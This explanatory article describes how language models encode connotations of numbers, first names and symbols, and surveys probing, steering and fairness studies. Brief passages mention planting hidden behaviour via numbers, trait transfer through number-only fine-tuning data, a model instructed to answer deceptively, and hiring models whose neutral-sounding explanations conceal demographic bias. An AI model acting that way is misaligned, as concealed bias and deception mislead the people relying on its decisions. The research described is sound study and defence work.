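# How Language Models Encode the Cultural Connotations of Numbers, Names and Symbols

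## How a token acquires associations, and how they are measured

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numbers or symbols. It assigns probabilities to the next token based on the ones before it. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, from which it learns both what words mean and which words they tend to appear with. The number 666 denotes a quantity, but it also suggests the devil to people who know the Book of Revelation. An association like this, which a token carries from its use in a culture beyond what it literally denotes, is called a connotation. First names, years and emoji have connotations too, and models learn many of them without being deliberately taught.

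A culturally loaded number in a prompt or a training set might shift a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Someone could also plant bad behaviour deliberately, using either such numbers or numbers with no cultural meaning. Whether anyone would notice depends on how models store associations.

### The path of one token

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens for a language model. In "The piano has 88", it may keep 88 as a single token. If so, the model first looks up 88 in a table that holds one learned vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

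The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds something. Each layer adds twice. Its attention heads copy in information from other positions, here perhaps from "piano", and then its feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

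$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l) + \text{feedforward}\big(x^l + \text{attention}(x^l)\big)$$

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream $x$ with a second set of learned vectors, the output vectors, again one per token. The score of a candidate next token $w$ is the dot product $x \cdot u_w$, where $u_w$ is the output vector for $w$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If training went well, "keys" gets one of the highest probabilities. The model makes this prediction from the last position because, in models of this kind, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt.

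### Why prediction teaches associations

The training penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty does not distinguish definitions from associations. The model reduces it by predicting the surrounding text better, whether that text is a textbook that factorises 88 or a forum post that signs off with it.

The simplest statistic behind this is co-occurrence, or how often two tokens turn up near each other compared with chance:

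$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that both tokens appear in the same short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. Suppose 88 appears in one window in 10,000 and "keys" in one in 5,000. By chance, they would appear together in one window in 50 million. If they actually appear together in one in a million, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9.

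*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the result that simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn the dominant patterns in a table of roughly these values, and derives the shapes the vectors should form. How often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so the twelve month vectors should lie on a circle, while historical years should form a curved line. Both shapes appear in large language models and in embeddings the researchers trained on Wikipedia. The circle remained when they deleted every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other words also vary with the season and still determine where the months lie. The experiment did not cover connotations, but if they behave like months, deleting every sentence that pairs 88 with Hitler would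 not necessarily remove the link.

Categories arise in a similar way. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in a taxonomy (owl, bird, animal) co-occur more often. They proved that, under mild conditions, this co-occurrence pattern alone makes the word vectors split first into broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then into finer ones. The output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B show the same structure. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) avoids the complications of real text by using an artificial language of 48 tokens with hidden semantic groups. The model was given only contexts and next tokens, but its embeddings recovered the groups, and did so more accurately when its predictions were better.

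Pair counts only partly explain how a token acquires associations. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tracked how models come to link words with tokens that describe a conversation's surroundings. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, relied on co-occurrence early in training, but co-occurrence alone didn't explain their later gains.

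### Keeping the senses of 88 apart

The number 88 has several unrelated associations. A standard piano has 88 keys, and people born in 1988 put the number in their usernames. In Chinese culture 88 means good fortune, because "eight" sounds like part of a word for getting rich, and in Chinese chat messages it can also mean "bye bye". The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism, lists 88 as white supremacist code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. White supremacists often combine it with 14, as in 1488. The same entry notes that ham radio operators use 88 for hugs and kisses. The ADL's *88 (hand sign)* cautions that few symbols stand for only one idea, and that readers must judge each in context.

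A token's embedding is the same vector in a piano catalogue and on a neo-Nazi forum, so it presumably blends all the token's uses. Only the layers above, which have access to the neighbouring words, can separate them.

A model can predict the next token better if it separates a token's senses. As a toy example, suppose 88 has four equally common senses, and "keys" follows it 90% of the time in the piano sense but never in the others. When "keys" arrives, a model that recognises the piano sense has a loss of $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. A model that lumps the senses together can give "keys" a probability of only 22.5%, for a loss of about 1.49. The difference is $\ln 4$, exactly the information in knowing which of four equally likely senses applies. Training therefore pushes the model towards separating senses, innocent or vile, wherever the context shows which one applies.

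Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how attention does this for ordinary words. They used pairs such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where one earlier word settles the meaning, and compared the two "lamb" vectors by cosine similarity, the standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

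Cosine distance is one minus this value. Pythia is a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the best Pythia model, these distances explained about 60% of the variation in people's judgments of how related the two uses were, compared with 15% in the smallest. The smallest model got close to its final level after 1.4% of its training. One of its attention heads placed an average of 76% of its attention on the deciding word, and when Rivière and Trott disabled the heads they had singled out, the model separated senses less well. But the smallest model's heads often missed the deciding word when a phrase like "kind of" came in between. The heads in a 410-million-parameter model were more robust.

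Word order also matters. In "88 piano keys", "piano" comes after 88, so it can't affect the vector there. That vector may still carry the piano sense, blended with others from the embedding, but the model can only use "piano" to single out that sense at later positions, which can attend back to 88. Measuring an association therefore requires choosing a position as well as a layer.

### Connotations and model-specific signals

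Connotations come from people and appear in their writing, so they exist outside any particular model. For example, a moderator who knows what 1488 means as a code will spot it in a dataset. Models from different companies should pick up roughly the same connotations to the extent that they train on similar text.

Psychologists have measured connotation since the 1950s with the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales such as warm–cold or ugly–beautiful. Ratings on dozens of these scales reduce with little loss to three dimensions: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applies the method to models by finding a direction in embedding space for each scale and measuring how far each token lies along it. A single good–bad score for 88 would average its associations as a lucky number and as a Nazi salute, which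 is a good reason to measure tokens in context too.

A model-specific signal is a statistical pattern in a model's output that reflects that model's own weights rather than an association people share. For example, a model that writes lists of three-digit numbers might slightly favour some of them because of the weights it happened to end up with. A glossary of symbols would not help a reader interpret this preference, because it has no cultural meaning.

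Such signals matter mostly through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an addition, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, which limits the changes the addition can make. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The fine-tuning data often comes from another model, called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student. A student can sometimes acquire a teacher's trait from data made up of numbers that are meaningless to any reader.

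### Reading a vector

The most common tool for finding a property inside a model is the linear probe, a simple classifier that scores a vector $x$ by a dot product with a learned vector $b$:

$$\hat{y} = b \cdot x$$

To build a probe for 88, a researcher would collect prompts that use it as hate code and prompts that use it innocently, run the model on all of them, save the residual stream at one layer and position, and fit $b$ to tell the two groups apart. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) do this with the vector at the last token. Other researchers have trained probes for the race and gender that a first name suggests. A probe can score well just by memorising which words carried which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which each word gets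 a random label. If a probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its score on the real ones is weak evidence that the model encodes the association.

Another tool, the logit lens, needs no labels. It applies the model's output vectors, collected in a matrix $W_U$, to a vector $z$ from an earlier layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z\,W_U)$$

The result is a list of the tokens that the intermediate vector already makes most likely. If "keys" ranks high halfway through the model, the piano sense has probably formed by then. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which Zhang and colleagues call its main weakness.

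Sparse autoencoders try to list a vector's ingredients without anyone naming them first. The idea rests on superposition: a model can store more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, provided that only a few are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes to read every one of them. Since $m$ enters only through its logarithm, there is room for a vast number of features, obscure connotations included. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rebuilds $x$ from a few active entries of a much longer list $a$:

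$$a = \sigma(x\,W_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = a\,W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{dec}$ is a feature, a direction that researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. There are typically 16 to 128 times as many features as entries in $x$. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on these features on 113 classification datasets, including ones with scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent gain over simpler methods. An ordinary probe is the sensible place to start when a researcher can already name the connotation.

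### What a vector contains and what the model uses

None of these methods can show that the model uses the associations they find. A vector may encode the meaning of 88 as a hate code even if later layers don't use that information. Testing whether they do requires an intervention, in which researchers change the vector and observe whether the output changes.

One kind of intervention is a steering vector. A researcher averages the residual stream over prompts that show a trait, subtracts the average over prompts that don't, and adds the difference $v$ back during a new run with some strength $\alpha$:

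$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

Activation patching instead copies a vector $\tilde{x}$ from one run into another and records the change in some output $F$, such as the score of "keys":

$$\Delta F = F(x \leftarrow \tilde{x}) - F(x)$$

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, used patching, cosine distance and the logit lens to study words like "bank" and "mouse" in three models. A word's vectors in two different contexts were furthest apart in the middle layers, then became somewhat more similar. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in late layers. The next-token predictions, however, kept diverging and differed most in the late layers. Patching a late-layer vector from one context into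 the other carried over about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens. So two uses of 88 could have fairly similar vectors by cosine distance near the end of a model and still lead to very different continuations.

The method itself accounts for some of that 95%, because little computation remains after a vector is copied late in the model. The sentence pairs also differ in more than word sense. One sentence begins "The bank of the river", where the vector at "bank" comes before any mention of a river. Scott and colleagues found that reordering a sentence moves a word's vector much less, so position can't be the whole explanation. Still, the lamb sentences give cleaner evidence about sense.

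In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show that the features a probe reads can differ from those a model uses to answer. They trained a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the probe's direction into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them by their contribution to it, then separately ranked features by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features nonetheless affected the probe's output more than the shared ones did.

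A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer vectors that influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from vectors that no longer influenced the answer. A probe's failure to find a connotation is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

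Part of the reason is geometric. Garg and colleagues point out that the direction along which a model stores a feature can differ from the direction that best reads it out. A good probe for "cat" has to be perpendicular to the directions of other features, such as "happy", and that can tilt it away from the cat direction. Pushing the model along the probe's direction may then have little effect, even when the feature matters.

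Interventions can also mislead. A patched vector may put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so an output can change simply because the patch disrupted the model's processing. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the model still answered "True" or "False" after each removal. Steering with a large enough $\alpha$ can change behaviour through a direction that the model hardly uses otherwise, so removing or swapping a vector is a better test of what the model ordinarily relies on.

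## What first names carry inside a model

Researchers know more about how models represent first names than about how they represent numbers or emoji. One reason is that public records show what share of the people with a given name are women, or Black, or Hispanic, so researchers can compare a model's associations with real figures. They can't make the same comparison for a number like 88, because no public records show how often people who write it mean Hitler.

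### The word-embedding association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to detect biases that people may not report. It times how quickly people pair, say, female names with words about family. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it to word vectors by replacing reaction times with cosine similarity. Their word-embedding association test takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. Each name $w$ gets a score for how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$:

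$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the names:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

Caliskan and colleagues measured how close names lay to other words in GloVe, a set of word vectors trained on web text. Male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words. Names typical of white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans did. The vectors also reflected facts, such as the share of people with a given first name who are women.

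The effect size is easy to misread because it only compares the two groups with each other. The researchers found a large effect of 1.21 in favour of young people's names over old people's names, even though both groups lay closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. Because $d$ is divided by the standard deviation, it can also come close to its maximum of 2 when the raw difference is tiny, as long as the names within each group score alike.

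GloVe has a single vector per word, so the test can't show what happens to a name in a sentence. Researchers have to look inside a language model to see that.

### Gender in context

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied 470 first names in four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. To find a direction that stands for gender, they took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's vector over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, and found the line along which the two members of a pair differed most. They left out "Mary" and "John" so that the direction would not depend on first names. The dot product of a name's vector with this direction measures how feminine the name is to the model.

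To check the direction, they trained simple classifiers to predict a name's usual gender, either from its whole vector or from this one number. In Llama-3.1-8B, both classifiers were right about 75% of the time. The single number was more accurate in OLMo-7B, at 81% versus 77% for the whole vector, but less accurate in Mistral-7B, at 68% versus 74%. A random direction was roughly as accurate as chance. The feminine score also rose with the share of women among people with the name.

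The next experiment gave the model a name and an occupation, then asked whether the person was male or female. The name appeared twice in the prompt, once before the occupation and once after. Because the model can attend only to earlier text, only the second occurrence can reflect the occupation. The vector for that second occurrence moved in the feminine direction after a mostly female occupation such as nursing and in the opposite direction after a mostly male one. The shift was largest for names that both men and women use.

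An and colleagues then tested whether this affects the models' decisions. They removed the names and pronouns from short biographies, inserted each of the 470 names in turn, and asked each model to guess the person's occupation. With 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, that came to about 3.55 million prompts per model. Llama recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names, and dietitians more often when they had feminine names. For a biography of someone who writes Christian devotional books for sports fans, Llama answered "pastor" when the inserted name was Luis or Logan and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

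The gender direction partly predicted these errors. For each occupation, An and colleagues measured how closely the femininity of a name's vector tracked the probability of the right answer, and compared this with the bias in the model's guesses. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. But the internal measure missed some biases in the guesses, such as those for nurses and journalists, and indicated biases for physicians and accountants that the guesses didn't show. The researchers also didn't alter the vectors, so their results can't establish that the gender direction produces the bias.

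### Race and ethnicity in single neurons

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for representations of race and ethnicity in individual neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and also altered the models. They used statements about ethnic groups and sentences from clinical notes rather than lists of first names, but names still appeared in their findings.

They first trained a linear probe to classify statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic remarks about minorities, by whether they concerned Asian, Black, Latino or Native American people. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens in the statement. It was right 74.9% of the time in Qwen, 75.2% in Mistral and 78.0% in Llama. With four equally common groups, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some statements name the group, so part of the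 probe's accuracy may come from detecting a word like "asians".

The probe learns one direction $w_c$ for each group $c$. The second step was to find the neurons that write in that direction. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons, in which each neuron $j$ contributes a fixed output vector $v_j$ multiplied by its current activation $a_j$:

$$\text{feedforward}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

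Hu and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last four layers by the cosine similarity between $v_j$ and $w_c$, and took the top 20.

Next they apply the logit lens to each neuron's $v_j$ to list the tokens it makes more likely. One Llama neuron promotes the Chinese surnames Li, Dong, Huang, Liu, Wang and Chen. Another promotes "Hispanic" and "Mexican" along with "Juan" and "Carlos", and a Mistral neuron promotes "Italian" along with "Giovanni" and "Francesco". So the models store some names together with nationalities and languages. A name on a résumé could plausibly bring in ethnicity this way, even when nobody has mentioned it.

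The researchers kept only neurons whose tokens clearly matched a group, so it is not surprising that the reported neurons look meaningful. The neurons' responses to text are better evidence, and these were mixed. In Llama and Qwen, the neurons for Latino people responded clearly to statements about that group. The neurons for Asian and Native American people were much less selective, and in some models their average activation on statements about their own group was negative.

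Finally, Hu and colleagues intervened on a task where the models made biased errors. The models had to label patients as White, Black or Asian using sentences from clinical notes that contain only indirect clues to race, such as a mention of an interpreter. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then multiplied the relevant neurons' positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, to make the neurons push away from their usual tokens. They did this separately for "direct" neurons, found using sentences that state the patient's race, and "indirect" neurons, found using sentences that mention only a language or country.

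Flipping the direct neurons eliminated the most common wrong label in all three models. Qwen now correctly classified all the sentences it had got wrong, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. Flipping the indirect neurons, whose cues are more like those a name gives, left part of the original bias in place. Stronger flips damaged the models. With a factor of 20 instead of 5, 63% of Qwen's answers were not valid labels. Hu and colleagues conclude that biased behaviour cannot be fully explained or controlled through a small set of neurons.

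Even the successful flips are weaker evidence than they seem. Qwen made only 36 errors and Mistral 21. The direct neurons also promote words like "Asian", which was one of the three permitted answers, so pushing against them lowers that answer's score almost by definition. When Llama mislabelled White patients as Asian, its direct Asian neurons had an average activation of −0.59. On average they were already pushing away from "Asian", so they can hardly have caused the errors, even though making that push five times stronger corrected most of them.

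### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Researchers have tested name effects most often in hiring. In a field experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which Wilson and Caliskan found a similar preference in AI systems that search résumés by comparing embeddings. The systems favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

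Language models that make hiring decisions often show the opposite bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models and found an advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled ones. Alignment training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, had moved the internal representations of race and gender towards higher hiring odds and that of disability towards lower odds. A name's connotations in ordinary text therefore don't determine which candidates a model will favour, because later training can change how the model uses them.

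A model may treat names differently internally even when it hires candidates at equal rates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for expertise in several models, and steering along it changed how often they hired candidates. The internal signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups even where the hiring rates did not clearly differ.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) is the most successful attempt to remove such differences. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removes bias in short, artificial hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks made the tests more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the instructions, gaps of up to 12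 percentage points in interview rates appeared in both commercial and open models, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' explanations of their reasoning sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

The fix works on the model's internal vectors, so Karvonen and Marks could only apply it to open models. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for inputs about each of two groups, such as White and Black candidates, and took the difference between the averages. After rescaling, this gave a direction $g$ of length one. They then computed the midpoint $m$ between the two groups' average positions along $g$. While the model runs, the method moves every vector $x$ to that midpoint:

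$$x \leftarrow x + (m - x \cdot g)\, g$$

Suppose one group's average position along the direction is 5 and the other's is 3. Every vector is then moved to 4, whichever candidate the text describes. The direction no longer distinguishes the groups, and everything perpendicular to it stays the same. Setting the position to zero instead can put a vector far from anything the model normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, some models, such as Gemma-3, stopped giving valid answers.

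Moving vectors to the midpoint cut the gaps to under one percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1 to 3.7% in the Gemma-3 models. In settings with no bias to begin with, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Nguyen and Tan had earlier erased a race-related subspace from two smaller models, but this reduced bias by only about 50% and worked poorly on prompts with a different format. The directions Karvonen and Marks took from short synthetic scenarios, however, also worked on real résumés.

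They also removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one of similar standing nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The models became biased again, and the same race directions reduced the bias. Race probably played some part, because directions that came from unrelated scenarios about race would otherwise be unlikely to help, though a college can also suggest other things, such as prestige.

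### One token or several

All these experiments assume that two names differ only in what they suggest about a person. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) shows that names also differ in how the tokenizer splits them. It may keep "Emily" whole, for example, but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The model then has one learned embedding for Emily but has to build its representation of Emilee from pieces that also occur in other words.

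Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter rolls, against the tokenizers of 12 models. Some models share a tokenizer, so there were eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names, less than 5%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12 models. The number of single-token names per model ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya-Expanse-32B.

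The split is far from even. The researchers looked more closely at 7,469 fairly common names with a clear association with one gender and one racial or ethnic group. Among these, 64.8% of the names typical of White men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of the names typical of Black women. Common and short names are more likely to get their own token, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects of frequency, length, race and gender:

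| Comparison | Odds ratio for being a single token |
|---|---|
| Frequency, one standard deviation higher (log scale) | 2.94 |
| Length, one standard deviation longer | 0.51 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander vs. White | 1.55 |
| Hispanic vs. White | 0.47 |
| Black vs. White | 0.42 |
| Male vs. female | 3.36 |

The odds are the probability that a name is a single token divided by the probability that it isn't. If a White-associated name has a 50% chance of being a single token, its odds are 1. A Black-associated name with the same frequency, length and gender association would have odds of 0.42, or a chance of about 30%.

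### How NameTrace scores a name

Nayeem and Rafiei built a method called NameTrace to find out whether this matters inside a model. They put together 200 pairs of names, 25 for each of eight groups defined by gender and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. In each pair, one name is a single token in three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B) and the other takes two or three tokens in all of them. Both names are typical of the same group and are similar in frequency, length and how strongly they suggest that group. The researchers used half the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

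Each name went into a prompt about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment or a loan. The prompt gives the same facts about every candidate and ends with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". At that point, NameTrace takes the vector from a middle layer and converts it into probabilities for a short list of adjectives, much as the logit lens does. The score for a name $n$ is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight for its adjective:

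$$S(n) = \sum_a P(a \mid n)\, w_a$$

The weights come from an existing dictionary of positive and negative words. For fellowships, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. In the medical task the signs are reversed, so a high score means greater concern. There, "worried" has a weight of 4.06 and "healthy" −2.88.

Here is an example with the real weights but invented probabilities, and only three adjectives. Say the middle layer gives these probabilities for two matched names:

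| Adjective | Weight | Single-token name | Split name |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 5.00 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| promising | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| lacking | −3.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The single-token name scores $0.30 \times 5.00 + 0.50 \times 0.94 - 0.20 \times 3.13 \approx 1.34$. The split name scores about 1.18, which is 0.16 lower. A shift of two percentage points from "lacking" to "excellent" is enough to produce this gap, because the two words have such different weights.

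The real gaps were 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring, 0.059 for medical concern and 0.051 for loans, averaged over the three models and measured on names not used in the set-up. Single-token names scored higher on all four tasks. The average gap was positive in each of the eight groups, and Black-associated names had the largest gaps of any racial or ethnic group on every task.

However, almost all of this comes from Qwen, whose gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366, compared with 0.002 to 0.026 for Llama and −0.003 to 0.004 for Ministral. When Nayeem and Rafiei extended the test to eight models, 23 of the 32 combinations of model and task had a positive gap. But that version used a different layer of Qwen and slightly different adjectives, and Qwen's gap for loans changed from 0.154 to −0.070, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The effect of splitting a name depends on the model,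 the task and the layer measured.

The gap also changes before it reaches the output. When the researchers applied the same score to the final predictions of the three main models, the gap became −0.100 for hiring and −0.213 for medical concern, which means the split names now scored higher. The gap was close to zero for fellowships, and the single-token names kept their advantage only for loans. As with the probes in the previous section, measurements from a middle layer may be a poor guide to the model's final output.

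Nayeem and Rafiei therefore also ran an intervention. For each model, they computed a direction that separates favourable adjectives from unfavourable ones, such as competent from incompetent. They then gave the model both names of a pair with identical qualifications and asked it to choose one. They added the direction to the single-token name's vector and subtracted it from the split name's, and then did the reverse. The probability of choosing the single-token name differed between the two edits by 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral. It shifted as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama, and for 195 in Ministral. The effect was larger than with random directions or directions from another task in Qwen and Llama, but in Ministral this was only clear at a slightly earlier layer.

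This shows that models can use information about competence stored at a name's position, but because the researchers added the difference themselves, it doesn't show that splitting a name changes whom the models choose. Llama responded to the edit as strongly as Qwen did, even though Llama's own gaps between single-token and split names were tiny.

### What this means for name-swap tests

In a name-swap test, a researcher changes only the name on a résumé and attributes any difference in the result to race or gender. NameTrace shows why this attribution can be wrong. Suppose that half the White-associated names in a test are single tokens but only a fifth of the Black-associated ones are, and that a single-token name scores 0.07 higher regardless of race (these numbers are also invented). The White-associated names would then score 0.021 higher on average, even though the model hadn't responded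 to race. Tokenization can also distort comparisons between models, because a name may be one token in one model and several in another.

The bias could also go the other way, since split names scored higher on hiring in the outputs of seven of the eight models that Nayeem and Rafiei tested. Tokenizers split Black-associated and female-associated names more often, so splitting might explain some of the preference for Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks found. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because their college test showed racial bias without using names. College names can also split differently, but intervening on the race directions reduced that bias too.

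Nayeem and Rafiei recommend checking how each model splits the names in a test. Evaluators can then choose names so that every group has the same proportion of single-token names, or report the results for whole and split names separately.

None of this proves that splitting a name causes the differences. A string gets its own token largely because it is common in the text used to build the tokenizer. A single-token name has therefore probably appeared more often in the model's training data too, and in different contexts, including text about famous people who share it. The researchers matched names by how common they are among people, mostly Florida voters, which isn't the same as how often they appear online. Emily and Emilee could be equally common in Florida but differ greatly in how often and in what contexts they appear online. In an earlier study of older models, An and Rudinger found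 that demographic associations, frequency and the number of tokens can each contribute to bias between first names. To isolate the effect of tokenization, researchers could train two models on the same text with tokenizers that differ only in which names they split.

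## Numbers as quantities, strings and cultural signs

Tokenization affects how models represent both names and numbers, but numbers also have a size. A model that processes 666 has to represent how large the number is, which digits it contains and what people associate with it. 666 and 667 differ in value by only 0.15% and share two of their three digits, but 666 is associated with the devil. A researcher measuring that association first has to rule out the effects of size and digits.

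### Size and digits

Researchers first studied how embeddings represent the size of numbers. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) trained small networks to find the largest of five numbers or add two together, given only the numbers' embeddings. If such a network succeeds on numbers it never saw in training, the embeddings must contain numerical information. *Learning Numeral Embeddings* (2020) limited its tests of magnitude to the 2,342 most frequent numerals in a Wikipedia corpus because every method had learned good vectors for those, while rarer numerals may have poor ones.

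Language models encode a number's size and digits in several ways at once. Zhu, Dai and Sui found that a linear probe can read a number's value from a model working on addition problems, while Levy and Geva found that models represent each of a number's base-10 digits separately. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number vectors also contain wave-like patterns, with the same frequencies in every model surveyed. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for example, has the same value at 8, 18 and 88. Probes designed for these waves recovered numbers much more accurately than a general-purpose relative of the logit lens, so a probe that assumes the wrong structure can miss information the vectors contain.

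Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, studied how a number's size and its digits interact. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate how similar two integers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model rated every pair of integers from 0 to 999, about a million comparisons. All six models encode each integer in this range as a single token, so differences in tokenization could not affect the ratings.

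They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. The numerical distance depends on the ratio between the numbers (the full formula also has a tiny constant to deal with zero):

$$d_{\log}(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|}$$

This equals one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, so 100 is as far from 200 as 400 is from 800. The other measure, edit distance, counts the fewest digit changes, insertions or deletions needed to turn one number into the other. By this measure, 200 is one step from 100 but three steps from 199.

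On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The researchers also used programming notation to label each value as a number, as in int(785), or as text, as in str(785). Edit distance alone explained 31% of the variation with the text label and 16% with the number label, so context reduced the influence of the digits but did not eliminate it.

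Marjieh and colleagues could also read both distances inside Llama-3.1-8B, using two linear probes trained on the vector at the end of the prompt. The numerical probe's output correlated with numerical distance at 0.92, and the edit-distance probe's output correlated with edit distance at 0.65. But the edit-distance probe's output also correlated with numerical distance at 0.53. Some overlap is unavoidable because numbers of similar size often share their first digits.

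This mixture can lead to mistakes. In one test, the models had to choose which of two test tubes, one with a compound at 685 parts per million and one at 791, was closer to a target of about 785. The right answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On three-digit problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five digits, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 47% of the time, close to guessing.

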